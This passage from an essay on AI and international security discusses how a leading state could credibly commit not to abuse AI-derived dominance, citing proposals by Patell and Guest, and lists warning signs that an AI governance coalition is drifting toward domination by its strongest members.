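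Promises of restraint are hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that matters to a state today may mean little once AI has made that state far richer and stronger. The state's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or power changes the old ones. Athens needed its allies when it founded the Delian League, but 30 years later both its needs and its ambitions had changed.

A state cannot prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose it pays m now and could later gain V by dominating its rivals. It ends up with V − m if it attacks and −m if it holds back. It has spent m either way, so an aggressive state will pay, wait and then attack. A promise not to attack becomes credible only if the state loses m when it attacks and keeps m otherwise, and if m is greater than V. Damage to its reputation is a loss of this kind, but probably far too small to deter a state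 that no longer needs anyone's goodwill.

Among the measures available now, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could:

- write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave
- give Congress more control over first strikes and covert operations
- stop the Defense Department from withholding information about secret AI-based weapons from most members of the congressional committees that oversee them
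- appoint leaders with a record of restraint.

None of these would convince a rival by itself. Developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably, and rivals could not rule out hidden models without intrusive inspections. A public rule about AI-based weapons might even alarm other governments by suggesting that the weapons were close.

Stronger measures would rely on physical limits. The United States could keep many of its chips in another country, which would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could build weapons with sensors that let them fire only after an enemy has struck, although either side might learn to deceive the sensors. A simpler device would stop a missile from working inside a rival's borders, since it only has to detect its own location. An automatic system could also disable American military data centres if the United States struck first.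 Patell and Guest regard all of these as speculative and far outside what Washington would accept today.

They also argue, more encouragingly, that a rival can decide against war without being certain that it is safe. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone such dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get there first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then abuse its position. If the three are independent, the combined risk is 12.5 percent. If the rival would lose 100 units from being dominated and 10 from a preventive war, war looks worthwhile at any risk above 10 percent. Measures that cut the chance of abuse from 50 to 30 percent would lower the combined risk to 7.5 percent, which is low enough to keep the peace. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why several modest measures might be useful together.

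Patell and Guest write about one country acting alone and leave open how several could make such commitments together. A treaty would make this easier, because inspectors could check for hidden models and a ban on larger models would slow the shift in power. Smaller members could ask the United States and China for these assurances as a condition of joining. Those smaller members should probably trust chips held abroad more than written promises, which Athens also gave its second league.

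### Signs that a coalition is drifting

Members are more likely to stop drift if they notice it early, before they have come to depend on the new arrangement. They could ask the technical body to publish a few figures every year from the start, so that they have something to compare later ones with. Some signs would be visible even without its help:

- **Sanctions outlast the violation.** Inspectors report that a state has complied, but officials add new conditions or talk about replacing its government.
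- **Exemptions go to the powerful.** Most permits for training above the limit go to American and Chinese companies, while similar requests from elsewhere fail.
- **Refusals follow commercial interests.** The council blocks chipmaking equipment for a member with a clean inspection record whose factories would compete with a council member's own.
- **Inspectors ask about other things.** They want customer lists, troop movements or the names of a researcher's political contacts, or they keep visiting military sites where nobody has found AI chips.
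- **Emergency rules become routine.** The Director-General reissues 30-day changes or lowers thresholds without publishing the tests that justified them.
- **Members lose the means to act alone.** Fewer of them keep their own inspectors, analysts and computing clusters, and more rely on information from Washington or Beijing.

Some of these signs can have innocent causes. American and Chinese companies may get most of the exemptions because they make most of the requests, so members should compare approval rates rather than totals. If 80 percent of those companies' requests are approved but only 20 percent of requests from other companies with similar safety records, the council should have to explain the difference publicly. A loss of members' ability to act independently deserves attention even while the coalition is behaving well, because most of Athens's allies had already given up their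 ships by the time they wanted to object.
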